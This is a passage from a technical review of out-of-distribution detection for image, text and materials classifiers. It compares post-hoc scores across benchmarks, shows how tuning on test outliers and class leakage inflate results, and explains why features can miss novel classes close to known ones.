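3. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of a known one. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned "animal" against "vehicle", in which case a cat is arguably an unusual animal rather than something new.
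4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell from the known ones by eye, which excludes pairs such as violin and viola, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. The next table compares AUROCs on this dataset with those on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source. The figures are percentages averaged over 13 convolutional networks.

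| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 |

ASH leads maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's 4.3-point lead on OpenImage-O also disappears on ImageNet-OOD. Maximum cosine has the largest remaining lead, at 0.9 points. It is a version of the maximum logit that ignores the length of the feature vector.

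The low figures for ReAct and nearest neighbours are weaker evidence. Both also trail softmax on OpenImage-O, but they beat it on far-OOD data in OpenOOD v1.5. Yang and colleagues used settings from the original papers for all 13 networks, which may not suit some of them.

The dataset also leaves out many of the hardest cases. It contains no organisms, so it has no unfamiliar birds or fish, and the third step removes other close relatives of known classes. The newer scores therefore lose their lead even on novel classes that are not especially close to the known ones. But the two datasets contain different classes, so we can't conclude from the table alone that the change of source produced the lead on OpenImage-O.

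Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD, which contains new classes, with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. They divided each dataset into 100 groups by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a separate network that had not been trained on ImageNet. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the restyled images of known classes more readily than the images of new classes. This comparison depends on how the separate network represents images. If its features capture little about style, the restyled images may be further from ImageNet-1K than the measured distances suggest.

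Zooming in on a single photograph of an ostrich gave a similar result. The classifier still recognised the bird with 98% confidence, and the photograph's maximum softmax probability was still higher than that of 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Its ViM score was higher than that of 99% of those images before the zoom, but only 62% after it.

Yang and colleagues also ran the scores on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any classes, so its AUROC should be about 50% on any data. The AUROC was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but blurred images scored as novel and noisy images scored as more familiar than the originals. Like the pixel score, this check reveals differences that a detector can use without learning anything about classes.

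### Counting changed images as known

Full-spectrum evaluation penalizes this sensitivity. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues keep the novel images of the standard benchmark but add three sets of images from the known classes: 10,000 images with corruptions such as blur and noise, the restyled images of ImageNet-R, and the newly collected photographs of ImageNet-V2.

With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD data and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD data. Most other methods also lost more than ten points on near-OOD data. MOS lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. It trains the classifier to sort images into broad groups before choosing a class.

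Varied training images helped here as well. The best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from applying a score called SHE to a classifier trained with AugMix. SHE compares an input's feature vector with a stored template for each class. With ordinary training, it reached only 61.2%. AugMix improved the result for maximum softmax probability by much less, to 63.1%.

When Yang and colleagues tested scores on ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R as the only known test data, the AUROC was 48.0% for maximum softmax probability and even lower for two newer scores, energy (38.9%) and ViM (35.9%). All three are below chance, which means that a restyled picture of a known class usually got a higher novelty score than a picture of a new class.

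### A "novel" class in the fitted data

Test sets can also fail because the detector has already learned from the class it is supposed to flag. Balachandran found such a case in a benchmark of scanned documents (*Decodable but Not Detectable*, July 2026). The detector switches off parts of a transformer at random and measures how the transformer's internal representation changes. With memos as the novel class, its AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance.

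The network had trained on memos, and the detector's model of known documents had been fitted to them. If memos had scored the same as the other documents, the AUROC would have been about 50%. Memos apparently lay closer to the centre of the fitted data than most other documents did. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. With Mahalanobis distance, it rose from 55.5% to 93.7%, and with nearest neighbours, from 63.4% to 92.4%.

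The proposed test for this leak compares two AUROCs. The first comes from a linear classifier trained to separate labelled examples of both groups. The second is the higher of those from two ordinary detectors, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, fitted only to known data. The test reports a leak if the first is at least 95% and the second is below 65%. A network trained on a class usually separates it well from the others, which makes the first AUROC high, while the second is low because the fitted data includes the class. A new class that is merely hard tends to be less separable. For one held-out newsgroup about Mac hardware, every ordinary detector was near chance, but the linear classifier reached only 88%.

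Balachandran tried the test on 52 cases built from four image classifiers. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean cases. Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", which the detectors scored as unusual even after being fitted to it. The one false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, a pair that is difficult even without a leak.

A more reliable check is to refit the detector without the suspect class and see whether its AUROC rises sharply. In the deliberate leaks, the best AUROC was between 25% and 78% with the class in the fitted data and between 81% and 100% without it. The check doesn't require retraining the network, but the network has still trained on the class, so the higher AUROC shows the leak and doesn't estimate how well the detector would handle a new class.

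The test flagged one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, again CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Standard image benchmarks therefore seem free of this leak. The test doesn't detect the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, though. One of the pairs it passed has CIFAR-10 as the known data and STL-10 as the novel data, which share nine of their ten classes. The better detector's AUROC of 77% to 80% on that pair must come largely from the change of source.

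### When a changed image should be flagged

A user may have good reason to want unusual images of known classes flagged. The ResNet-50 labels 76.2% of the standard ImageNet test images correctly, but only 54.4% once the full-spectrum images are included. Someone who acts on the classifier's answers needs to know when they are likely to be wrong, whether the cause is a new class or a blurred image. For this user, a detector should flag a blurred dog only if the classifier has mislabelled it.

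Yang and colleagues separately tested failure detection, where the detector should accept only the images that the classifier labels correctly. Maximum softmax probability did best in all five of their comparisons. On ordinary ImageNet images mixed with ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit, even though the maximum logit was 0.7 points better at detecting new classes on the same images. The two scores ranked the novel images almost identically. The maximum logit gained its small advantage in detecting new classes by giving higher scores to known images that the classifier had got wrong, but failure detection requires those images to score low.

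The case for flagging is weaker if the aim is to find new classes, for instance to collect training images. A reviewer who receives blurred images of dogs has to remove them by hand. Zhang and colleagues add that a person would not call such a dog something new, and that a system that withholds its answer on every flagged image loses correct answers along with wrong ones.

Flagging every changed image makes sense when the user wants to detect the change itself. For example, a hospital may need to know that a scanner's settings have drifted before anyone relies on further results. A benchmark for this purpose should count changed images of known classes as images to be flagged, and report results on them separately from results on new classes.

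## Whether gains carry over to new data and new classifiers

People who use a detector rarely have the classifier it was tested on, and they will encounter novel inputs it wasn't tuned on. Researchers have checked how much this matters by changing the datasets, the outliers used for tuning, the classifier or the field of application.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared maximum softmax probability, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance under one training procedure. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The novel images came from these three datasets and from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN scenes, STL-10 and CelebA, a collection of faces. Excluding pairs with overlapping classes left 16 combinations of known and novel data. They chose settings without using novel images, and repeated the whole comparison with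 a tenth of the training images. The table shows the number of pairs on which one score had a higher AUROC than another.

| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats softmax | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats softmax | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No score won on every pair, which is the basis for the paper's title. Mahalanobis distance looks like a fairly dependable winner with all the training images, but the counts don't include the size of its wins or losses. The reversal with less data is more striking, since someone choosing between Mahalanobis distance and ODIN would pick Mahalanobis distance with 50,000 training images but ODIN with 5,000.

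Tajwar and colleagues blame the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from so few images. They support this with a score that needs no covariance, the average squared Euclidean distance to a sample of training images from the closest class. It beat Mahalanobis distance on four pairs with the full data and on ten with a tenth of it. Tuning the settings of ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on novel images did not remove the reversal. After tuning, Mahalanobis distance won on 11 pairs with the full data and on six with a tenth of it.

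Even the 14 wins over softmax may not hold elsewhere. In OpenOOD v1.5, plain Mahalanobis distance trailed softmax on both near-OOD and far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Rankings in that benchmark also changed with the known data.

### Where confidence fails and where distance fails

Tajwar and colleagues built two toy datasets of points in a plane to argue that no score of either kind, however well designed, could perform best on every dataset. On both of these, a linear classifier labels every test point from the known classes correctly, and so does a rule that copies the label of the nearest training point. One detector uses the linear classifier's softmax confidence, and the other uses the distance to the nearest training point.

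On one toy dataset, the novel points lie far from both the known points and the boundary between the two classes. The distance detector has an AUROC of 100%, and softmax has 0%. An example with one feature, x, shows why. Suppose the two classes sit around −2 and 2, and their logits are −x and x. A known point at 2 gets a confidence of 98.2%. A novel point at 10 is 8 units from the nearest known class, but it gets a confidence of almost exactly 100% because confidence keeps growing with distance from the boundary.

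On the other toy dataset, the known points are widely scattered, the novel points lie next to the boundary, and a few stray known points lie close to the novel ones. Softmax has an AUROC of 100% and distance has 32.5%. To see why distance does worse, suppose there is one feature and the training points are at −9, −5, −1, 1, 5 and 9. A novel point at 0 has a confidence of 50% but is only 1 unit from a training point. A known test point at 7 has a confidence near 100% but is 2 units from the nearest training point, so the distance detector wrongly scores it as more likely to be novel than the point at 0.

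These examples can't show how often each arrangement occurs among real feature vectors. They do rule out a general guarantee for either kind of score, because the right choice depends on where the novel inputs fall, which a user usually doesn't know in advance.

### Fitting on one outlier source and testing on another

Many detectors need novel images to tune their settings. A common check is to tune on some images from a novel dataset and test on other images from the same dataset, as Liang and colleagues did for ODIN. This check exposes a detector that has memorised individual images, but Lee and Kang point out that it misses one that has learned to recognise the dataset.

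To measure the difference, they split the known images into halves A and B and also split each novel dataset in two. They then fitted the same detector in two ways for each novel dataset t.

- Under the within protocol, they fitted it on A and one half of t, and tested it on B and the other half of t.
- Under the hold-out protocol, they fitted it on A and the fitting halves of all the other novel datasets, and tested it on the same images as before.

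If w(t) and h(t) are the two AUROCs, then

inflation = average over datasets t of ( w(t) − h(t) )

Inflation is the part of a reported result that depends on exposure to the test dataset rather than to outliers in general.

They also needed a baseline with nothing to fit, and designed VarRatio for the purpose. With the sign chosen so that a high score means "probably known", it is

S(x) = log( variance over classes of d_c ) − log( min d_c )

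where d_c is the squared distance to class c, as in Mahalanobis++. Multiplying all lengths in the feature space by some number k multiplies every d_c by k² and their variance by k⁴. This adds 2 log k to the score of every input, so the ranking stays the same, and no constant has to be adjusted to the scale of a particular network's features.

Lee and Kang used 11 public ImageNet classifiers and trained six architectures on CIFAR-100. The table gives average AUROCs in percent. The "13 summary scores" include the energy, the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the top two logits. The single constant is α, the weight MahaVar gives to the variance of the distances.

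| What they fitted | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant, on the benchmark's tuning dataset | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| One constant, on the test dataset | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Weights for all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

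A linear fit to all the features reaches an AUROC of 94.5% on CIFAR-100, but only 74.7% on a dataset not used for fitting, which is six points below the unfitted score. At the 95% threshold, the fit accepts 26% of novel images under the within protocol and 80% under the hold-out protocol.

Fitted detectors do better on ImageNet. The linear fit loses seven points when it is fitted without the test dataset, but it still beats VarRatio by 2.5 points, and it does so on all 11 classifiers. So some of the gain from fitting on outliers can carry over to new data, but far less than the within protocol suggests.

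The loss is also largest on near-OOD datasets, where detection is hardest. On ImageNet, the linear fit's inflation was 15.1 points on SSB-hard and 7.6 on NINCO, the two near-OOD datasets, compared with 2.8 on OpenImage-O and 3.8 on iNaturalist. Fitting a detector on far-OOD datasets apparently does little to help it detect novel classes close to the known ones.

Choosing a single constant on the designated tuning dataset did not inflate the results, so this common practice seems safe. The tuning datasets (OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100) are also used for testing, but this overlap affects only one of the five ImageNet test sets and one of the six for CIFAR-100.

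VarRatio is a strong baseline on average, but it does not beat maximum softmax probability on every dataset. Its near-OOD AUROC was higher on ImageNet (82.0% against 77.2%) but lower on CIFAR-100 (76.5% against 78.1%).

### What the fitted detectors learn

Ordinary overfitting would get worse with more parameters. Lee and Kang tested this by replacing the 13 weights with neural networks of up to 540,000 parameters that used the same 13 scores. On ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4% under the within protocol and fell from 90.2% to 89.8% under the hold-out protocol. This wider gap shows some extra inflation, but much less than a linear fit to the raw features produces with about a thousand weights.

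They argue that inflation depends mainly on whether the detector can identify which known class an input is close to. Suppose texture photographs tend to land near the ImageNet class "honeycomb". A detector fitted on half of these photographs can learn to flag inputs near that class. This will work just as well on the other half, but it won't help detect photographs of plants, which land near other classes.

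Lee and Kang isolated this effect by fitting a linear detector in two ways. They first listed each image's distances to all the known classes in a fixed class order and fitted the detector to these lists. Then they sorted each list from smallest to largest and fitted the detector again. A sorted list contains the same numbers but no longer shows which class is closest. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted lists. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8. The fixed order led to more inflation on all 17 classifiers.

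(On ImageNet, the fixed order still had a slightly better AUROC under the hold-out protocol, 90.1% against 88.9%. Knowing the class can help on new data. It just makes the reported figure a poor guide to how much.)

For linear detectors, a short formula describes the loss. Let Δ be the displacement from the average known image to the average image of the test dataset, measured in the same scaled space as Mahalanobis distance. A detector fitted on the test dataset itself separates the two groups along Δ. One fitted on other datasets uses their average displacement instead, which lies at some angle θ to Δ, and along that direction the separation is only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The difference is

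loss of separation = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

With 13 summary scores, ‖Δ‖ averaged 1.61 and cos θ averaged 0.89, giving a loss of about 0.18. With 13 random directions of the feature space, ‖Δ‖ was 0.55 and cos θ was 0.40, giving a loss of about 0.33. The features lose more separation despite having less to begin with, because each novel dataset is displaced in its own direction. Across 274 combinations of classifier and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses. A developer can therefore estimate the inflation from the fitting data alone, without running the hold-out test, provided that data includes several novel datasets.

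Fitting a detector on more outlier datasets reduces the inflation. When Lee and Kang fitted the fixed-order detector for CIFAR-100 on one other dataset, the inflation was 25.9 points. With five, the most the benchmark allows, it was 16.8 and still falling. Outlier exposure similarly depends on the choice of outliers.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at detecting new ones. If this held generally, users could choose the most accurate network available. But most comparisons of this kind mix different architectures, so it's hard to tell what causes the correlation.

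In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc scores on each of 56 existing ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Some networks had been trained on heavily altered images, some had been trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and others had used newer recipes designed to raise accuracy. The novel data were the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets of OpenOOD v1.5, plus MNIST, a set of clothing images and some synthetic images.

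Averaged over the scores, detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it, so on average accuracy is nearly useless for predicting detection in the upper range. Most of the networks below 76% were trained against adversarial perturbations, so the rise may partly reflect the effects of that training.

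Individual scores varied widely around the average. ReAct and SCALE, which rescales activations much as ASH does, performed much worse on the more accurate networks. Performance barely dropped for GEN or for GRAM, a score from 2020 that compares correlations between features at many layers with those of training images. ASH, SCALE and ReAct each did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that this is because researchers developed these scores on that network.

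They also split the variation in AUROC into its sources. The distance of the novel data from the known data (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34%. The combination of network and score accounted for 21%, more than either the network or the score alone. When they left out the near-OOD data, the combination's share rose to 33%. All the scores perform poorly on novel classes close to the known ones, so the choice of score matters less there.

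A score that depends heavily on the network can still be a reasonable choice. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.2 out of 21, and ASH also finished near the top. GRAM came second, at 6.5, and lost on average only 1.7 AUROC points relative to its result on the standard network. Krumpl and colleagues consider the scores that lead existing benchmarks a safe choice for an ordinary ResNet-50. For a network trained with strong regularisation, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis distance.

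The classifier's accuracy affects the scores differently partly because some scores separate novel images less well from misclassified known images than from correctly classified ones. Maximum softmax probability separated novel images from correctly classified known images with an average AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. The figures were 89.1% and 84.0% for nearest neighbours, and both were 89.7% for GRAM. However, GRAM was no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes among known images, while maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 84.8%.

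### Label smoothing and mixup

Torchvision, a widely used software library, offers two sets of weights for many of its networks. The newer weights come from a longer training recipe and are more accurate, but they are often much worse for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao looked for the cause by training networks on 200 ImageNet classes and adding one part of the newer recipe at a time.

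Most of the ingredients made little difference, including longer training, averaging the weights over time, erasing random patches and altering colours. Two ingredients hurt, and both change the labels, either alone or along with the images.

Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class below 100%. With the usual strength of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 90.01% for the correct class and 0.01% for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit leads every other logit by log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. With ordinary labels, a larger lead always lowers the loss further.

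Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. An image that is 60% dog and 40% cat gets targets of 60% and 40%, which again discourages a large logit. Used alone, mixup raised accuracy from 86.4% to 86.9% and lowered the AUROC of the maximum logit from 87.0% to 84.0%.

Shrinking the logits does not harm detection if they shrink by the same proportion for all images. Suppose a known image has a top logit of 10 and a novel one has 8. If both shrink by 30%, they become 7 and 5.6, and the known image still scores higher. But if the known image's logit shrinks by 30% and the novel one's by only 10%, they become 7 and 7.2, and the detector wrongly ranks the novel image as more likely to be known. Xiong and colleagues measured such uneven shrinkage for both label smoothing and mixup. This is plausible because training acts directly on the known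 images and affects novel ones only through the features they share.

The next table compares torchvision's two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-1K. It gives each score's AUROC, in percent, on near-OOD and far-OOD data. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images.

| | Older weights | Newer weights | Newer weights, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
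| Maximum logit | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| ASH | 84.0 | 53.5 | 81.7 |
| NNGuide | 86.7 | 65.8 | 77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Accuracy on known images | 76.2 | 80.9 | 80.3 |

ASH, the best score on this architecture in OpenOOD v1.5, drops almost to chance on a more accurate version of the same network. The performance of nearest neighbours, which ignores the logits, changes little between the two versions. ASH's 84.0% on the older weights is about three points below the average of Zhang and colleagues' near and far figures, so the settings probably differed.

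The last column shows a repair that takes little compute. Xiong and colleagues kept the features and retrained only the last layer, without label smoothing or mixup. This brought the maximum logit back to its old level and recovered most of ASH's loss, but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. A tenth of the training images was enough for a clear improvement. NNGuide, which also compares features, recovered only about half of its loss. This suggests that some of the damage is in the features.

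A setting tuned on one of these networks may not suit the other either. Lee and Kang found that the best weight for MahaVar's variance term was 0.076 with the older ResNet-50 and 0.0073 with the newer one. The variance of the class distances is about 24 times the distance to the nearest class in the older network and more than 1,500 times in the newer one. When they divided out this scale before transferring the weight, MahaVar beat Mahalanobis++ on all 11 of their ImageNet classifiers.

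### Transformers

ReAct and ASH also perform less well when the network is not a ResNet. In OpenOOD v1.5, ReAct beat maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50 by 1.4 points on near-OOD data and 8.4 on far-OOD data. Across Lee and Kang's 11 ImageNet classifiers, five of them transformers, ReAct scored 1.4 points lower than maximum softmax probability on near-OOD data and about one point higher on far-OOD data, even though Lee and Kang favored ReAct by choosing its cap for each classifier on the test data.

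Zhang and colleagues suggested that researchers unintentionally tune their detectors to convolutional networks, and Krumpl and colleagues interpret their own results as support for this. ReAct caps the largest activations and ASH removes the smaller ones, and both suit the positive activations in a ResNet's last layers. The final features of many transformers are distributed differently, with both positive and negative values, so there is no strong reason to expect the same changes to help.

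But architecture may not be the only cause. Torchvision's transformers also detect out-of-distribution inputs less well than their accuracy would suggest, and retraining the last layer without label smoothing and mixup improved their detection too. An older ResNet and a modern transformer differ in training recipe as well as architecture. The energy score, which leaves the activations unchanged, is no more reliable across classifiers. Its average AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% over Lee and Kang's ImageNet classifiers.

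### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* applies 24 post-hoc scores to 14 medical datasets, in three separate benchmarks.

| Task of the classifier | Near-OOD data | Far-OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Tell dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue in slides of one cancer type | Other cancer types, in humans and dogs | Cervical and breast cell samples with other stains |
| Name the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery | Other instruments and other operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
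| Tell healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

Findings from natural-image benchmarks do not carry over, so a hospital that picks the winner of such a benchmark will probably get a worse detector than it could have had.

*OpenMIBOOD* defines near-OOD slightly more broadly, though, and includes images that belong to known classes. A CT scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease counts as near-OOD, even though one of the two known classes is the correct label, because a classifier trained on MRI scans can't be expected to classify it correctly. Similarly, slides of another cancer contain the same dividing cells and lookalikes as the training slides. A change in the ranking could therefore come from the medical images or from the broader definition. The broader definition may well be the right one for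 a hospital, since the classifier's answer is unreliable whether or not the class is new.

The benchmarks also include milder changes, such as smoke in the surgical videos or a different MRI scanner, in a separate group. *OpenMIBOOD* argues that a detector should be able to detect these too, because medical training sets are often too small to train a classifier that can handle them.

### Plankton

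Marine biologists use classifiers to count plankton in underwater images, and new species turn up regularly. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) divided images from Daya Bay in China into 54 known classes, 26 near-OOD classes of other plankton, and 12 far-OOD classes such as bubbles, fish eggs and drifting particles. They added seven ordinary image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, as a second far-OOD group. The table gives AUROCs in percent for seven of the 22 scores they tested.

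| Score | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.4 | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Energy | 94.7 | 87.5 | 94.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.9 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| ViM | 96.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| ReAct | 93.7 | 92.6 | 83.8 |
| ASH | 91.9 | 91.9 | 74.2 |

The rankings differ a lot from those on ImageNet. ViM is best or nearly best in every column, although it trailed softmax by 3.9 points on ImageNet's near-OOD data. ASH trails softmax in every column, by more than 13 points on ordinary images.

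Near-OOD detection works surprisingly well here. Softmax scores detect unfamiliar plankton better than photographs of cats and trucks, even though some near-OOD classes are very close to known ones. For example, the known classes include two types of calanoid, a small crustacean, and the near-OOD classes include two more. One possible reason is that a classifier must learn fine details to tell 54 kinds of plankton apart, and those details also help it detect new kinds. Han and colleagues chose the near-OOD classes partly because they were rarer or less important to monitor, not only for their resemblance to known classes.

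New scores again help least on novel classes close to the known ones. ViM removes a third of softmax's error on unfamiliar plankton and nearly all of its error on ordinary images. At the 95% threshold, ViM still accepts 23% of the unfamiliar plankton, compared with 35% for softmax.

All these figures are somewhat inflated, because Han and colleagues trained nine architectures and reported each score on the one that gave it the best test results. A user with a fixed network would often get worse results, especially with ASH or ReAct, which Han and colleagues found to depend strongly on the architecture. ViM and nearest neighbours were less sensitive to it.

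Across five scores and four architectures, classifier accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.67 with detection of near-OOD plankton and 0.61 with detection of bubbles and particles, but no significant correlation with detection of ordinary images. The evidence is weak because it comes from only four architectures. Three had accuracies between 94.9% and 96.2%, and the fourth, a vision transformer, had 90.5%, so the vision transformer alone could account for much of the correlation.

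### Materials

The poorest results come from networks that predict a number instead of a class. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested post-hoc detectors on graph neural networks that represent a material as atoms linked to their neighbours and predict properties such as a crystal's stiffness or refractive index. Scores that depend on logits, such as maximum softmax probability and energy, have no direct counterpart in these networks, so the study used 15 detectors that need only the feature vector. It used ViM without its logit term and combined ASH and ReAct with distance scores.

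One test used four architectures trained on five material properties, with groups of materials, such as all carbides or all cubic crystals, held out as novel. This gave 264 settings with enough data. Every detector's median AUROC was within one point of chance. The best detector, based on the angle between feature vectors, had an average AUROC of 53.1% and exceeded 55% in only 13.5% of settings.

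Yu and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of known and novel materials, to test whether the features differed between the two. It averaged 54.3%, although it came close to 100% in a few settings. In most settings, then, a better formula would not have helped, because the features did not contain a difference that a simple classifier could find.

It is less clear that a detector should have flagged these materials, because in 111 of the 264 settings the network's predictions were no worse on the held-out group than on familiar materials. An image classifier cannot correctly label a pickup truck if that class was missing from its training, but a network trained without carbides may still predict their stiffness well. Where predictions were worse on the held-out group, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better as the gap in error grew.

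## Why a classifier can miss classes close to its own

In most of the materials tests, a simple classifier could find almost no difference between the features of known and novel crystals. Li and colleagues argue that image classifiers have a related problem. A post-hoc score measures how unusual an input's features are or how unsure the network is about the label, not the probability that the input belongs to a new class.

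### A network that never needed to know about dogs

One example is a ResNet-18 trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). It labels 95% of test images from these classes correctly, but its feature vectors for dogs almost entirely overlap with those for cats in a plot of the two main directions. Mahalanobis distance flags the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

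A likely reason is that features separating a novel class from the known ones may do little to reduce the training loss. Suppose the known classes are cats, airplanes and trucks, and the network has learned a feature for fur, which is enough to tell cats from the other two. Once it gives cat images a 99% probability of being cats, the gradient on the correct logit, whose size is proportional to 1 − p_y, is a hundredth of its maximum. A feature for muzzle shape would separate cats from dogs, which are a novel class, but it would hardly lower the loss any further, so training does little to produce it. If foxes were also a known class, that feature would lower the loss by helping to separate them from cats.

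The example doesn't prove that the network lacks such a feature. The feature vector has 512 directions, and dogs could differ from cats along some that the plot omits and whose contribution to the distance is obscured by noise. Networks also learn more than this argument implies. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier detects near-OOD classes with an AUROC of 88% in OpenOOD v1.5, although its loss doesn't reward detecting them.

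The problem can also occur with distant classes. Li and colleagues trained a LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, on automobiles and trucks, and it was as confident about dogs as about trucks. But the problem is more likely with close classes, because they may differ from the known ones in only a few ways, and the network may not have learned to detect any of them. A distant class usually differs in many ways, so the network has probably learned to detect at least one of them for its own task.

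Bayes' rule shows what the scores leave out. If p(x) is the density of known inputs, q(x) the density of novel inputs and π the share of inputs that are novel, then

probability that x is novel = π·q(x) / (π·q(x) + (1 − π)·p(x))

Known images contain information about their own distribution, p, but not about the distribution of novel images, q. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability of novelty directly, but any such method needs an assumption about q. Relative Mahalanobis distance in effect assumes that new classes appear in the same region as old ones, and outlier exposure assumes that they resemble the training outliers. The scores do measure something other than the probability of novelty, but nobody can estimate that probability from known images alone.

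### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Feature scores can fail in two ways. The network may map known and novel images to the same feature vectors. Or their features may differ in a few directions, but the distance also counts many irrelevant directions that can hide the difference, as Ren and colleagues found when they analyzed CIFAR features.

Li and colleagues measured both faults in two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as novel data.

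1. They computed the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance on all features.
2. They found the directions in which the known and novel features, pooled together, vary most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. The gain over step 1 is the error due to irrelevant features.
3. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on labelled known and novel feature vectors and tested it on held-out ones. The gap between its AUROC and 100% is the error due to indistinguishable features.

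Suppose the three AUROCs were 75%, 87% and 93%. Irrelevant features would then account for 12 of the 25 points missing from a perfect score, and indistinguishable features for 7. The remaining 6 would have other causes, such as a poorly shaped distance.

Choosing the best directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to find the useful directions from known images alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they did little better than plain Mahalanobis distance with these transformers, and sometimes worse.

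The best directions also depend on the novel data. With the smaller transformer, the top 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it clearly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing the best directions in advance therefore requires knowing which novel classes will turn up.

Balachandran found a similar gap in tests on images, text and scanned documents, and calls such novelty "decodable but not detectable". A linear classifier trained on labelled known and novel examples, using a 77-number summary of how each network responds to disturbances, had AUROCs between 87% and 100%. It beat the best detector fitted only to known data by 0.1 points for a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, mostly by 2 to 10 points for near-OOD classes, and by 29 points for the newsgroup about Mac hardware.

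Balachandran's geometric explanation assumes that the known features form one Gaussian cluster and that a novel class has the same scatter but a different mean. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance then depends on how many standard deviations separate the means, but not on the direction of the difference. A linear oracle can use the direction because it is trained on novel examples.

The effect is easy to calculate. If the means are δ standard deviations apart in a space of D features, then

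AUROC of the best linear oracle = Φ(δ/√2)

AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ≈ Φ( δ² / (2√(D + δ²)) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses D = 640, as in the earlier example.

| Distance between the means (δ) | Linear oracle | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 53% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

At δ = 2, the features contain enough information for good detection, but the distance is almost useless.

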